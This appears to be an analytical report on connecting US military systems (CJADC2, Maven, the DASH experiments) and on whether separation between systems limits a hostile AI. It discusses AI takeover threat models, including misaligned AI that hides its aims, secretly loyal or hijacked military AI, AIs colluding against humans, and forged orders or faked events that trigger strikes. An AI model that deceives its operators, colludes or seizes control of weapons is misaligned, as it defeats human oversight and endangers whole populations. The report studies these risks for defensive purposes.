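# Networked kill chains, combat clouds and the loss of separation between military systems

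## Why separate military systems might limit a hostile AI

Armed forces use many separate computer systems. Over decades, each service has bought its own radars, radios, planning software and weapons, usually from different companies, and much of this equipment cannot readily pass data or orders to the rest. A system isolated in this way is called a silo. The United States, its allies and Ukraine are now connecting their silos, because a force loses time when it finds a target with one system and strikes it with another. The separation may also have had an unplanned benefit, because an intruder, or an AI system with aims of its own, would also have to get from one silo to another.

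The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Suppose an air force radar picks up an aircraft that only an army missile battery is close enough to shoot down. If the two systems are separate, the radar's software cannot send its track (the running estimate of where the aircraft is and where it is heading) to the battery's software. An operator has to read the position off one screen and pass it on by voice or chat, and a soldier at the battery has to type it into another system before anybody can fire. The Pentagon's nickname for this work is "swivel chair" analysis, which GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes in *Defense Command and Control* as an analyst entering data by hand from different systems.

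The radar example is simplified, but military staff do retype data from one system into another. In *From Sensor to Shooter, Faster*, Lewellen, Patrick and Jennings (2019) described soldiers and airmen who watched many chat windows and copied targeting data into their own systems, which caused delays and mistakes. The three worked on a US Army project to replace the copying with software. On 5 April 2019 an Air Force control centre in California sent a request for artillery fire to the 101st Airborne Division's artillery in Kentucky, and a program translated it on the way from the Air Force's message format into the Army's. Such translation is difficult partly because one message in the new format sometimes needs several in the old. The transfer took minutes and skipped the layers of organisations that such a request would otherwise have passed through.

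Lewellen and colleagues saw this as a step from the kill chain to the kill web, a network in which any suitable sensor can work with any suitable weapon. In an air-defence example from the defence news site Warrior Maven, data from a ground radar and an F-35 fighter were fused into one track, which started the launch of a Patriot missile that had not been designed to work with those sensors. Officers who want more of this have good reasons. A battery that can fire only on what its own radar detects can't fire once it loses that radar. Colonel Tyler Donnell of the US Army's Fires Center of Excellence warned against ending up with a Sentinel radar that can pass its data only through air-defence channels, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics specialists.

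### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the case for a hidden benefit in silos runs as follows.

1. To take over a country by force, an attacker must control a large part of its armed forces at the same moment, or the rest will step in.
2. Where the force consists of separate systems, the attacker must enter each of them, and every entry costs effort and risks discovery.
3. Integration connects the systems, so that one node (any computer, service, account or AI agent on the network) can affect many units.
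4. Integration therefore replaces many entries with one, and removes a barrier that would have stopped a single hostile AI.

This report calls this supposed barrier protective fragmentation. Much of the reasoning behind it predates the current worry about AI. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, applied it to human attackers in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He argued that the features that make digital systems useful also weaken their users. In the summary quoted in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, he observes that concentrating data and control makes operations larger and more efficient, but also increases how much one successful attack can steal or subvert. He adds that digital systems let users act without the hierarchy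 of human approvals that older systems required, and that those approvals had worked as safeguards.

Danzig's point about approvals applies fairly well to the retyped track. The person who copies a target from one system to another slows the process, but might also notice that the target makes no sense. It is unclear how often this happens. Lewellen and colleagues mention the copying only as a source of delay and error.

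In a conference talk of the same name, Danzig (2015) advised armed forces to presume that their systems are vulnerable, to strip important ones down to the functions they need, and to add checks outside the network that rely on analogue parts and on people. He was willing to give up some benefits of digital systems for this, as Langner, an industrial security firm, noted in its summary of his report. He recommended adding deliberate barriers, not keeping whatever old equipment armed forces had. Incompatible message formats are also barriers, but they are by-products of procurement and nobody chose where to put them.

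### How much of a force an attacker needs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, discusses takeover by military AI in some detail. Their attacker is usually a person, whether a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company. They add that a misaligned AI might hide its aims, help such a person gain power and then seize it for itself. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as cyber offence and military planning, far more capable than any that existed when they wrote in April 2025.

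They argue that coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse, and that fully autonomous drones and robots would remove this check. They describe four ways someone could use military AI to stage a coup. A leader could have the machines built to obey him alone; a developer could make them secretly loyal; a hacker could seize them; or someone with exclusive access to advanced AI could quickly and secretly build a private force.

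Separation between military systems would protect much better against some threats than others. It should help most against a hacker. It would hardly slow a leader who lawfully commands every military AI, because he could send orders through each separate channel, even if their formats were incompatible. A private force would not need the existing systems at all.

Forethought judges that militaries are already vulnerable to cyberattack despite considerable security measures, but that current systems are not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. If so, what protected a government in 2025 was mainly that a hijacked system still needed people to do the fighting, and the separation between systems added little. Separation would become important only once machines that act on orders without a soldier in between make up a serious share of the force, and by then the systems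 may be fully integrated.

The premise that an attacker must control a large part of a military is open to question. Forethought itself points out that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, where these could keep the others from intervening. An attacker attempting a coup therefore needs only a small force in the right place to obey and the rest to hesitate or be paralysed. Separating the army's network from the air force's does not stop an AI that commands the battalions around the capital, though it may help the air force keep its own view of events and its ability to act. The share of the military an attacker needs depends on what the rest can still see and do.

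### Whether separate systems mean separate break-ins

Having to hack many separate systems adds much to an attacker's work only if the systems have different weaknesses. Forethought gives two reasons to think that a future attacker could hack many at once. A small group with far better AI than anyone else might find flaws in a wide variety of systems at the same time. The systems might also share flaws, because one company's AI systems may by then have designed most military equipment in a hurry, reusing the same software and techniques.

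Dan Geer, a computer security specialist, makes the general point in an essay for the Hoover Institution: complexity hides the ways in which systems depend on one another, and correlations that nobody has acknowledged make extreme outcomes more likely. Two military networks with no cable between them can run the same operating system or take updates from the same contractor. On an organisation chart they are silos. For somebody who holds the right flaw they are close to being one system. (The arithmetic of this belongs with the later section on measuring a node's reach.)

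Old isolated systems are also often badly defended. Security staff find it harder to patch and monitor a machine they cannot reach over a network, and isolation keeps a remote attacker out only until a technician plugs in an infected laptop. A dozen neglected systems might be easier to break into than one shared network guarded by a full-time team, which can also repair a flaw everywhere at once. Both this view and the opposite one are plausible, but neither rests on measurements. The number of separate systems is therefore a poor guide to safety unless one also knows how well each one is defended.

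### See, advise, order, disable

Even where integration does turn many entries into one, a lot depends on what the single entry is good for. A node on a military network may be able to do up to four things to a unit:

- see its data, such as its position, its ammunition and the tracks on its radar;
- advise its commander, by proposing a target or by drawing the map on which he bases his decision;
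- order it, by sending an instruction on which the unit or its machines will act;
- disable it, by cutting its links, corrupting its software or locking out its operators.

A node can have one of these powers without the others, and most of the gain in the radar example comes from seeing. The battery needs the air force's track, but the air force doesn't need control of the battery's weapons to provide it. American practice has kept seeing separate from control of weapons. A speaker named Coleman, whose remarks AFCEA published, said that the US services coordinate and keep out of each other's way, but do not take command responsibility for each other's weapons. He said that doing so would require changes to the law and to the plan that divides up American military commands. So an AI that had captured an air force node might see every army battery in the region but have no authority to task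 any of them.

Laws about which military service may order a launch are only a limited safeguard, because they bind officers and not the launcher's software. If the software is programmed to check only that an order has the right format and a valid digital signature, it will accept a forged order from the wrong service that meets both conditions.

An attacker may also succeed without tasking authority, the permission to issue orders that others will act on. In a hypothetical scenario from Forethought, several companies supply the military with AI advisers, but most personnel use the best one. A group of officers hacks it and has it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support in the ranks and is already over. The adviser controls no weapons, but its advice keeps the rest of the force in barracks, so nobody resists when a few units take the government buildings.

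The power to disable may be the most underrated of the four. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. A general staff loses control of units that cannot move or communicate, even if nobody else commands them. Forethought's hackers would disable some systems and seize others.

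The best-known academic version of the worry, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider's "capability/vulnerability paradox", is also most naturally read as being about disruption. In her 2019 article she argues that a military revolution creates pockets of dangerous instability when it makes states dependent on a capability their adversaries can exploit, and that more centralisation and more dependence on data could push the digital revolution that way. An earlier essay, The National Interest's *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox*, defines a state as digitally dependent, rather than digitally enabled, when it no longer keeps analogue or hard-copy methods in case the digital ones fail. In the version that CNAS (2016) published, such a state may suffer a crippling first strike, or may strike first itself for fear of losing the systems it needs to fight.

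Schneider writes about war between states, so her work supports only part of the argument above. It applies to an enemy who disables a force, but much less to one who turns the force against its owner. It does suggest that connection is less dangerous when a force has a fallback. A battery crew that still knows how to work from voice radio and its own radar can benefit from the network and keep fighting when it goes down.

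### An AI that is already inside

The discussion so far has been about a hostile AI that breaks into systems. This applies to a compromised AI, one that an outsider has taken over or manipulated, because the outsider has to get into the first machine and then work his way to others, and every incompatible system on the route makes this harder. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its operators did not intend, has valid permissions because the operators installed it and gave it an account. It doesn't need to break into any system that its account can already access.

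NYU's *Richard Danzig of the Rand Corp. Delivers the Fifth Sloan Foundation Lecture* reports a lecture in which Danzig used a similar human case, Edward Snowden's, to illustrate how much one attack can take from a networked system. Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, had access to 1.7 million documents. He started with a legitimate account, so defenses against outsiders would not have stopped him.

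An insider is limited by what its employer lets it do and puts within its reach. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an AI system's permissions (what it is authorised to do) from its affordances (the resources and opportunities around it). They recommend giving an AI no more permissions than its task requires. In high-stakes settings, including the military, they also want developers and officials to check how a failure could cascade through connected systems. They warn that a very capable AI might persuade poorly informed users to grant it more permissions.

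A silo crudely limits an AI's affordances. An AI that plans army supply runs on an isolated network cannot send a message to a navy missile, whatever its goals or account permissions. Once the networks are joined, only permissions prevent this, and someone must have set them correctly. The simplest form of the argument seems to be that separation limits an insider even if nobody foresaw the misuse.

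 The point in plain words is that an isolated network stops an insider even when nobody thought to forbid the particular thing it tries.

The limit disappears if every separate system runs the same AI. Copies of one model with the same hidden aim could act alike on separate networks without communicating. Forethought therefore wants several independent AI companies to supply any military's systems, including the AI that designs the weapons. It also wants control over military AI distributed so that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Different weapons could answer to different officers through the ordinary chain of command, or a large group of weapons could accept orders only after several people had approved them, perhaps with a court able to veto. Forethought also suggests a hard-coded off-switch in human hands. The switch would need guarding too, because it could be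 used to disable the systems it controls.

Forethought's rules concern who may give orders and have very little to do with whether data can flow. A fully networked force could follow them, while a force that bought all its AI from one supplier would break them even if its systems were not connected.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers the hope that widespread access to AI will create a balance of power, in which AIs from different makers hold each other in check. He argues that this balance won't help if the AIs have goals different from those of humans and are willing to coordinate with each other. The outcome would then depend on how the AIs' total numbers and resources compare with those of people. Karnofsky assumes this coordination for the sake of argument and leaves open how likely it is.

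The same dispute arose over *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one AI ends up controlling the world and kills everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied that defence remains possible if, among other conditions, physical security is run by local authorities that are not all controlled by a single AI. Critics granted that a government might well buy from several companies, so that different AIs ran different military units. But they objected that AIs with entirely separate histories could all turn out misaligned, overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Defenders asked why an AI would side with other AIs. They argued that a single faction could inform on the rest, and that humans can back an offer with courts and contracts, while an AI in the middle of an illegal seizure of power has little to back its promises. The critics doubted that people would offer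 enough, and expected that beyond some level of AI ability officials could no longer tell which faction to believe.

Neither side has evidence that would settle this. The question matters a little for military networks because a joint network would give colluding AIs a ready way to communicate, though the critics expected them to find one anyway.

None of these arguments rests on a direct test of technical fragmentation, such as an exercise in which the same attackers face a joined force and a divided one. The nearest thing to a test is a study of people. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) examines counterbalancing, the practice of setting other security forces against the regular military. Using data on security forces across many countries and sixteen case studies, De Bruin found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason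 to resist and much less by making it hard for the forces to coordinate. A Peace Research Institute Oslo reviewer of her later book was unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and considered that view consistent with her findings.

De Bruin's result weakens the case for relying on separate military systems. Incompatible message formats make coordination harder, but they don't give anyone a reason to resist. Human forces may be a poor guide to machines. But if they are any guide, two separate air-defence networks, each built to obey every correctly formatted order, would lack the reason to resist that made the rival forces in her study effective.

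## CJADC2: the American plan to connect every service, and how far it has got

The largest effort to join separate military systems is the Pentagon's Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). It is a plan for commanders to use data from every service, and from allies, when they make decisions and issue orders. "Joint" refers to the services, "combined" to the allies, and "all-domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. If silos protect the US military from a hostile AI, CJADC2 is the effort most likely to end that protection.

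Senior defence leaders wanted the change because their existing command arrangements could not meet the demands of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). The Pentagon set out its goals in 2019 under the name JADC2, formed a coordinating team in January 2020, and added "Combined" to the name in 2023 to stress data sharing with allies.

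Officials at first promised to connect every sensor to every shooter. *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control* (Vergun, 2022) still described JADC2 as a system the military was developing for that purpose. By the time of GAO's audit, published in April 2025, a senior Air Force official thought the slogan unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO describes CJADC2 as a concept that guides spending on many systems, old and new. The Pentagon requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 activities in fiscal year 2025, but there is no single product to buy and no fixed end point.

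### Sense, make sense, act

The Pentagon released a public version of its strategy in March 2022, nearly a year after the defence secretary had signed the full one. Breaking Defense (2022) called it "a bit of a damp squib", because its eight pages revealed little about how the services would make the idea work. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command and Control Strategy* (2022) does divide command into three steps: sense, make sense and act. In the earlier example of the air force radar and the army battery, the radar would put its track into a shared pool of data (sense). Software would combine the track with other reports, estimate what the aircraft is about to do and help find a battery in range (make sense). A commander would then decide, and the network would carry the order to the battery (act). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military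 AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes AI as central to the second step.

In October 2024 the coordinating team settled on 12 functions that systems under CJADC2 should perform. Some involve sensing, such as tracking a target as it moves between domains. Others are advisory, such as generating courses of action and selecting the best. Several involve command, including giving direction to allied forces and managing rules of engagement. CJADC2 therefore covers much more than sharing tracks, which produced most of the gain in the radar example.

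In its 2022 strategy, the Pentagon proposes to speed up decisions with "pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", meaning permissions that commanders grant in advance and that take effect when a certain event occurs. An intruder who can fake the event in the shared data might then trigger the response without holding any tasking authority. The risk depends on which actions the permissions cover and whether a person still checks the event, and the strategy's public summary has no details on either. The Pentagon also wants to eliminate single points of failure and train junior commanders to carry on when their links are down. Both measures would help against an attacker who can only disable systems.

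### What each service is connecting

The Pentagon chose to lay CJADC2 over the services' own programmes and not to replace them. The main ones are:

- **Air Force and Space Force:** the Department of the Air Force Battle Network, which includes the Advanced Battle Management System. It joins about 50 programmes for sensors, communications and battle management, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Accelerating Decision Advantage Across Air & Space*.
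- **Navy:** Project Overmatch, which is meant to keep widely scattered naval forces in contact under attack. The Marine Corps develops its own contribution, Project Dynamis, jointly with the Navy. Short of money and people, the Marines act as an integrator for the other services, as ExecutiveBiz's *USMC to Evaluate Ditto Software for Project Dynamis Advanced Networking* explains.
- **Army:** Project Convergence and, more recently, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a common data layer for sensors, vehicles, weapons and software from different companies.

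The combatant commands, which run operations in a region or a field such as transport, also have projects. GAO gives eight examples, including the Joint Fires Network, a prototype that shows commanders in the Pacific a shared picture of targets and helps them plan strikes across services.

### The audit of April 2025

GAO worked on its audit from December 2022 to April 2025. It met officials from the Joint Staff, the coordinating team, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, and all 11 combatant commands. It found that "swivel chair" work was still the norm in the Pentagon's large operations centres, partly because data arrives in different formats or at different levels of secrecy. AI tools cannot sort through data that is separated in this way.

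GAO concluded that, six years after the effort began, the services were pursuing their projects largely in isolation and without clear goals. Several combatant commands could not explain how their work contributed to CJADC2. GAO examined plans, spending and management, and did not test whether someone inside one service's network could get into another's. Its finding does not show that the networks are separate, because projects managed in isolation can still run on the same infrastructure.

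Some of the work had produced results. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told GAO that new ways of sharing and processing data let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. Its planners had also been combining operational and logistics information by hand in slide decks. After the digital office connected two large data systems, they could see immediately whether supplies would support a plan. These are the commands' own accounts, and a count of targets does not show that the strikes were well chosen. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) accepts that AI tools greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran, but finds that this did not bring strategic success.

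GAO recommended a framework to guide investment and measure progress, a way to share lessons from experiments, and a plan to identify and deal with the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations and partly with the first, replying that its existing process for managing groups of programmes would meet this need. GAO accepted that this could largely work, but noted that the Pentagon had not fully applied the process to CJADC2. In late July 2026 GAO still listed all three recommendations as open, meaning it had not confirmed that the Pentagon had carried them out, though the Pentagon may have made some progress.

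Another GAO report, which The Washington Times (2026) covered in February, helps explain the delay. The Pentagon's research chief has no power to certify the services' budgets and must persuade them to cooperate. His office led work on a prototype for coordinating attacks across services, apparently the Joint Fires Network, but could not order any service to pay for it. The prototype stalled and is now going to the Air Force. In January 2026, DefenseScoop reported, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the digital and AI office under the same research chief. That office co-chairs the CJADC2 team, but the research chief can't make the services pay for what the team wants.

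### What keeps the silos in place

GAO's audit describes four main causes of separation between military systems. Each can hinder an officer, but they differ a good deal in how well they would stop an intruder.

**Incompatible data formats** hinder both. Each service wrote its own requirements, and contractors built systems to their own designs. Major Ryan McLean led the programme for Maven Smart System, battle management software used across most US commands. He writes in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that even the shared standards are hard to find, because many sit in restricted repositories or in PDF files that software cannot use directly. Engineers in different places therefore solve the same problem separately. Incompatible formats also hinder an intruder who wants one system to act on another's orders, but a gateway that translates between formats will translate his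 messages too, unless it checks who sent them. He can also shut down a machine he has already entered without a common format.

**Classification** is the only one of the four designed to keep people out. Military data at each level of secrecy may be confined to certain networks, and officials told GAO that moving it between levels caused some of the longest delays. An intruder on a lower network also has to cross between levels. But classification divides data by secrecy, not by service. Army, Navy and Air Force systems can all be on one secret network, and an intruder there can try to reach any of them without crossing a classification boundary. GAO also heard of a secret database that is important to cooperation with Australia and Britain but carries a label barring all non-Americans. The label keeps out allied officers, though an intruder with a stolen American account might still get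 in.

Separate budgets hinder only legitimate users, not attackers. They can lead services to buy different equipment, which would make a single flaw less useful to an attacker, but services can still choose the same equipment. Maven, for example, has spread across commands with their own budgets, and officials from several organisations told GAO they feared dependence on one contractor's AI software.

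**Contractor ownership of interfaces** also mainly hinders the government, which owns the equipment. Software systems exchange data through an application programming interface (API), a defined point of access. If a contractor owns the API, the government may be unable to connect other software or make updates. An intruder does not need a licence, and although a secret design may slow an intruder, it can equally slow the government's security staff when they try to repair a flaw.

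Sometimes the barrier is a person's reluctance. Steckler describes a warship captain who postponed an AI-based software update during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis because he was unsure about using it in combat. This is an obstacle for those who want rapid adoption, but it also means that a faulty or poisoned update would not have reached his ship while he waited.

### The link to nuclear command

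The nuclear command and control system lets the US president order or call off the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that it consists of 250 separate systems. Linking it to the conventional network is the fourth of five lines of effort in the 2022 strategy. The strategy's public version has one sentence on this, which says the JADC2 approach will "collaborate and integrate" with nuclear command "where appropriate". There is no public account of which systems would be connected, or in which direction data or orders would flow.

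Senior officers have openly defended the link between nuclear and conventional command. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2022 that a "great extent" of overlap was necessary, according to C4ISRNET's *How JADC2 is improving nuclear command and control* (2022). He said the United States had never kept the two kinds of command apart and never would. But Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, in charge of nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, said in an interview reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine that the nuclear system was completely separate when he was a lieutenant. The two men may have had different parts of the nuclear system in mind. Certain missile-warning radars already serve missile defence as well, and one group of hardened satellites carries both nuclear and conventional communications.

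Richard made a practical case in remarks that the Los Alamos Study Group reposted. He said that aircraft on nuclear missions must know where other aircraft are, that conventional links give nuclear orders additional routes if the usual ones fail, and that the country could not afford two complete systems. The second point is strong, because additional routes make it harder for an attacker to cut the president off from his forces.

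Each route also gives intruders a possible way in. A study covered by Breaking Defense warned that replacing analogue nuclear equipment with digital would speed up decisions and help JADC2, but would make it harder to keep intruders out and to trust suppliers. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that technical upgrades will not be enough without urgent attention to governance and to resilience across domains. Sharing systems between nuclear and conventional forces also risks unintended escalation. Pentagon officials have said that an attack on nuclear command assets would be highly escalatory. An enemy who wanted only to cut conventional forces' communications might strike a satellite that nuclear forces also use, and Washington might mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear war.

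No public evidence suggests that a conventional node could order a nuclear launch. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decision, and Congress has since declared that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action. False warnings are probably the more realistic worry, since a human in the loop can judge only the information he receives. The nuclear system has a deliberate safeguard against them, of the kind Danzig recommended. It assesses whether an attack is under way using two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, so an intruder would have to fool both. That protection would weaken if both readings passed through the same vulnerable software on the way to the president.

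### How much separation was left in late 2026

Much of the separation between the services' systems remains, at least for weapons. Officials of the digital and AI office told GAO that the department would not have a single data repository or integration layer, and the services still pay for their own networks. The Army's network is the best documented. In a report of 20 August, GAO (2026) called on the Army to develop a detailed fielding schedule and estimate total costs. According to MeriTalk, the Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

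The evidence of faster progress comes mostly from people with a reason to be optimistic. Anduril, which supplies NGC2's data layer, says Army, Marine Corps and Navy systems exchanged information in tests without anyone transferring it by hand. In October it announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend the layer, according to MeriTalk's *Army Awards Anduril Up to $1.8B to Scale NGC2 Across I Corps*. The work will begin with I Corps, which oversees four divisions in the Pacific. Osborn (2026) went further in November, claiming in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* that tanks, drones, ships and fighter jets can now connect almost seamlessly, but the officer he quotes was describing the tools of a single Army division.

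Headquarters are more closely connected than weapons, because most combatant commands already use Maven. An AI that had taken control of such shared software could probably observe and advise much of the force well before it could task the force's weapons directly.

Pentagon leaders want to narrow that gap. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the digital and AI office to open data for AI use across the mission systems of every service, according to GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI*. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, has an AI strategy (2026) that includes Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". These are orders and plans, and in August 2026 Steckler still found that military AI consisted mostly of narrow tools that help people process data.

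## Maven Smart System: one battle management platform across US commands

Maven Smart System is the battle management software that American commands now share. The US government owns it, and Palantir, a US data-analysis company, operates it on the government's behalf. Staff use it to find targets, choose weapons and keep track of their own forces. How much of the American military a hostile AI could direct through Maven depends on what the software does at each step between a sensor and a weapon.

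### One target, from sensor to strike

Most of what outsiders know about how Maven is used once a target appears, such as an enemy missile launcher driving out of a shed, comes from Palantir's public demonstrations. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes these demonstrations.

1. A satellite and a drone photograph the launcher, and a listening post picks up its radio. Maven takes in data of this kind from more than 150 sources. It also holds records of American troops and supplies, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. The software only sees at this step, but it sees its own side as well as the enemy.
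2. Image-recognition programs that have learned from millions of labelled pictures draw a yellow box around the launcher. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that nobody may strike. A coloured box is already a form of advice, because it is a judgement that can be wrong.
3. The software combines the separate reports on a map. This is advice too, since commanders decide on the basis of the map.
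4. A function named the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which aircraft, ship or battery should attack the launcher, and with which munition. The software is still advising.
5. An officer accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters report that Newsmax carried.
6. The headquarters sends the target to the unit that will fire. The officer gives the order and the software can carry it.
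7. Staff check the result in the same interface, as ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) notes. The software is back to seeing. If it mistook a fuel truck for a launcher at the start, the people checking the strike may be looking at the same mistake.

The public knows least about how the order reaches the weapon. John Cogbill, a general in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, told a conference in August 2024 about Scarlet Dragon, an exercise in which his corps used Maven. He said it began as a test of using AI to find possible targets and then "digitally pass[ing] those targets to a shooter" (MeriTalk, 2024). An officer told C4ISRNET that passing a target this way now takes less than a minute. The "shooter" may be a gun crew reading a screen or a weapon's own software, and only a crew can question an order to fire at a school.

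According to the Department of War, the corps tested new drones and shared targeting data through Maven at the December 2025 exercise. Sharing data with drone operators does not mean steering their drones. It is not publicly clear whether any weapon would act on a message from Maven without a person receiving it.

### From drone footage to 100,000 users

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to use machine learning to find objects in drone footage. Google, the first technology partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir then built the current command software. The Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised its ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025. NATO bought its own version of the software that spring.

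On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September. Unlike an experimental project, a program of record has its own line in the Pentagon's long-term budget. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven from the agency that analyses satellite imagery to the Pentagon's digital and AI office, and put the Army in charge of future contracts. GAO had found that CJADC2 had no single product at its centre, and the order comes close to making Maven that product.

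The number of users grew quickly during the war with Iran. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These figures may count everyone with an account, not just regular users. Tom's Hardware put active users at just over 20,000 in its article on the March order.

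Cameron Stanley, the head of the digital and AI office, said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). He also wants to use it for supplies, budgets and unit readiness.

The Marine Corps followed on 1 October 2026. Its earlier licence covered selected units, and only on the military's secret network, according to Terrill in Military Times. The new one covers every command, including the reserves, on any network a Marine has permission to use. A person familiar with the work told Vincent that this means Maven's unclassified, secret and top secret versions.

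This growth removes separation in two ways unrelated to weapons. First, although classification still separates the networks on which Maven runs, an attacker who finds a software flaw on one network may be able to exploit it on another if he can reach it. Second, the old analysis systems let staff notice disagreements. If two programs placed a launcher in different valleys, somebody had to find out why. That check disappears when everyone uses one program, unless the military keeps some of the old ones running for comparison. In return, staff no longer lose time to disagreements caused by stale data and typing errors, which were probably much more common than sabotage.

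### What officials say Maven achieved

Terrill reports that defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran during the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign of 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Central Command had already claimed a tenfold increase to GAO before the war. Harper quotes Stanley's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days.

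Officials supplied the figures for 96 hours and for the whole campaign, and both are counts of targets. They do not show how many targets were correctly identified, how many civilians died, or how many strikes would have happened without Maven. Air staffs usually draw up target lists before a planned campaign, so Maven may have sped up work on many targets that it did not find. Still, the software probably made planning much faster.

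In the other well-known comparison, XVIII Airborne Corps used about 20 soldiers in recent exercises to match the efficiency of a targeting cell that had needed 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American lobby group. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* explains that the older process was slow because people collected data, sought permission and matched munitions by hand. The article draws on *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the corps adopted Maven.

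The comparison is between an exercise and a real war two decades apart, and other technology also advanced in that time. It also compares output, so it does not show that 20 people catch as many mistakes as 2,000. Even a far smaller reduction in staff would be a serious military advantage, because a headquarters of 2,000 people is hard to move and easy to find, which makes it vulnerable to an enemy with long-range missiles.

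### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Better measurements exist for a different set of AI tools, which the US Air Force tested in three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams had about two weeks to build tools for one part of a battle manager's job, and the Air Force compared the results with what people did unaided. In the first experiment, average decision time fell sevenfold, according to Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist quoted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. In the second and third, the task was to produce courses of action, or worked-out options for a commander.

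DASH-2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a given target. Six companies and one military team took part. People produced three options in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, Major General Robert Claude told reporters. But the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, which can block the sensor's view of the target.

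The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gave a more favorable account, in which the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, because people under pressure also produce plans that don't work. The same article says that one change to an algorithm would have raised the software's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The software was producing recommendations faster than anyone could check them.

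DASH-3 followed in September with harder problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met that standard.

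Those two percentages are not a fair comparison. The 97% is the best tool's result, and the Air Force's account gives no average for the rest. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the best tool's developers had also carefully prepared the briefing documents so that their software could process them (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The organisers deliberately took the human participants outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, and one junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified imitations of the networks and data they were used to.

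The simulation did not fully model weather, which had caused problems for the software in DASH-2. People entered airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% score therefore does not prove that the developers had solved the problem with clouds.

Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. Frost said participants would love to have the tools tomorrow. The experiments provide good evidence that software can widen the range of options people consider in an unfamiliar situation, but much less evidence about a trained crew doing familiar work on its own equipment.

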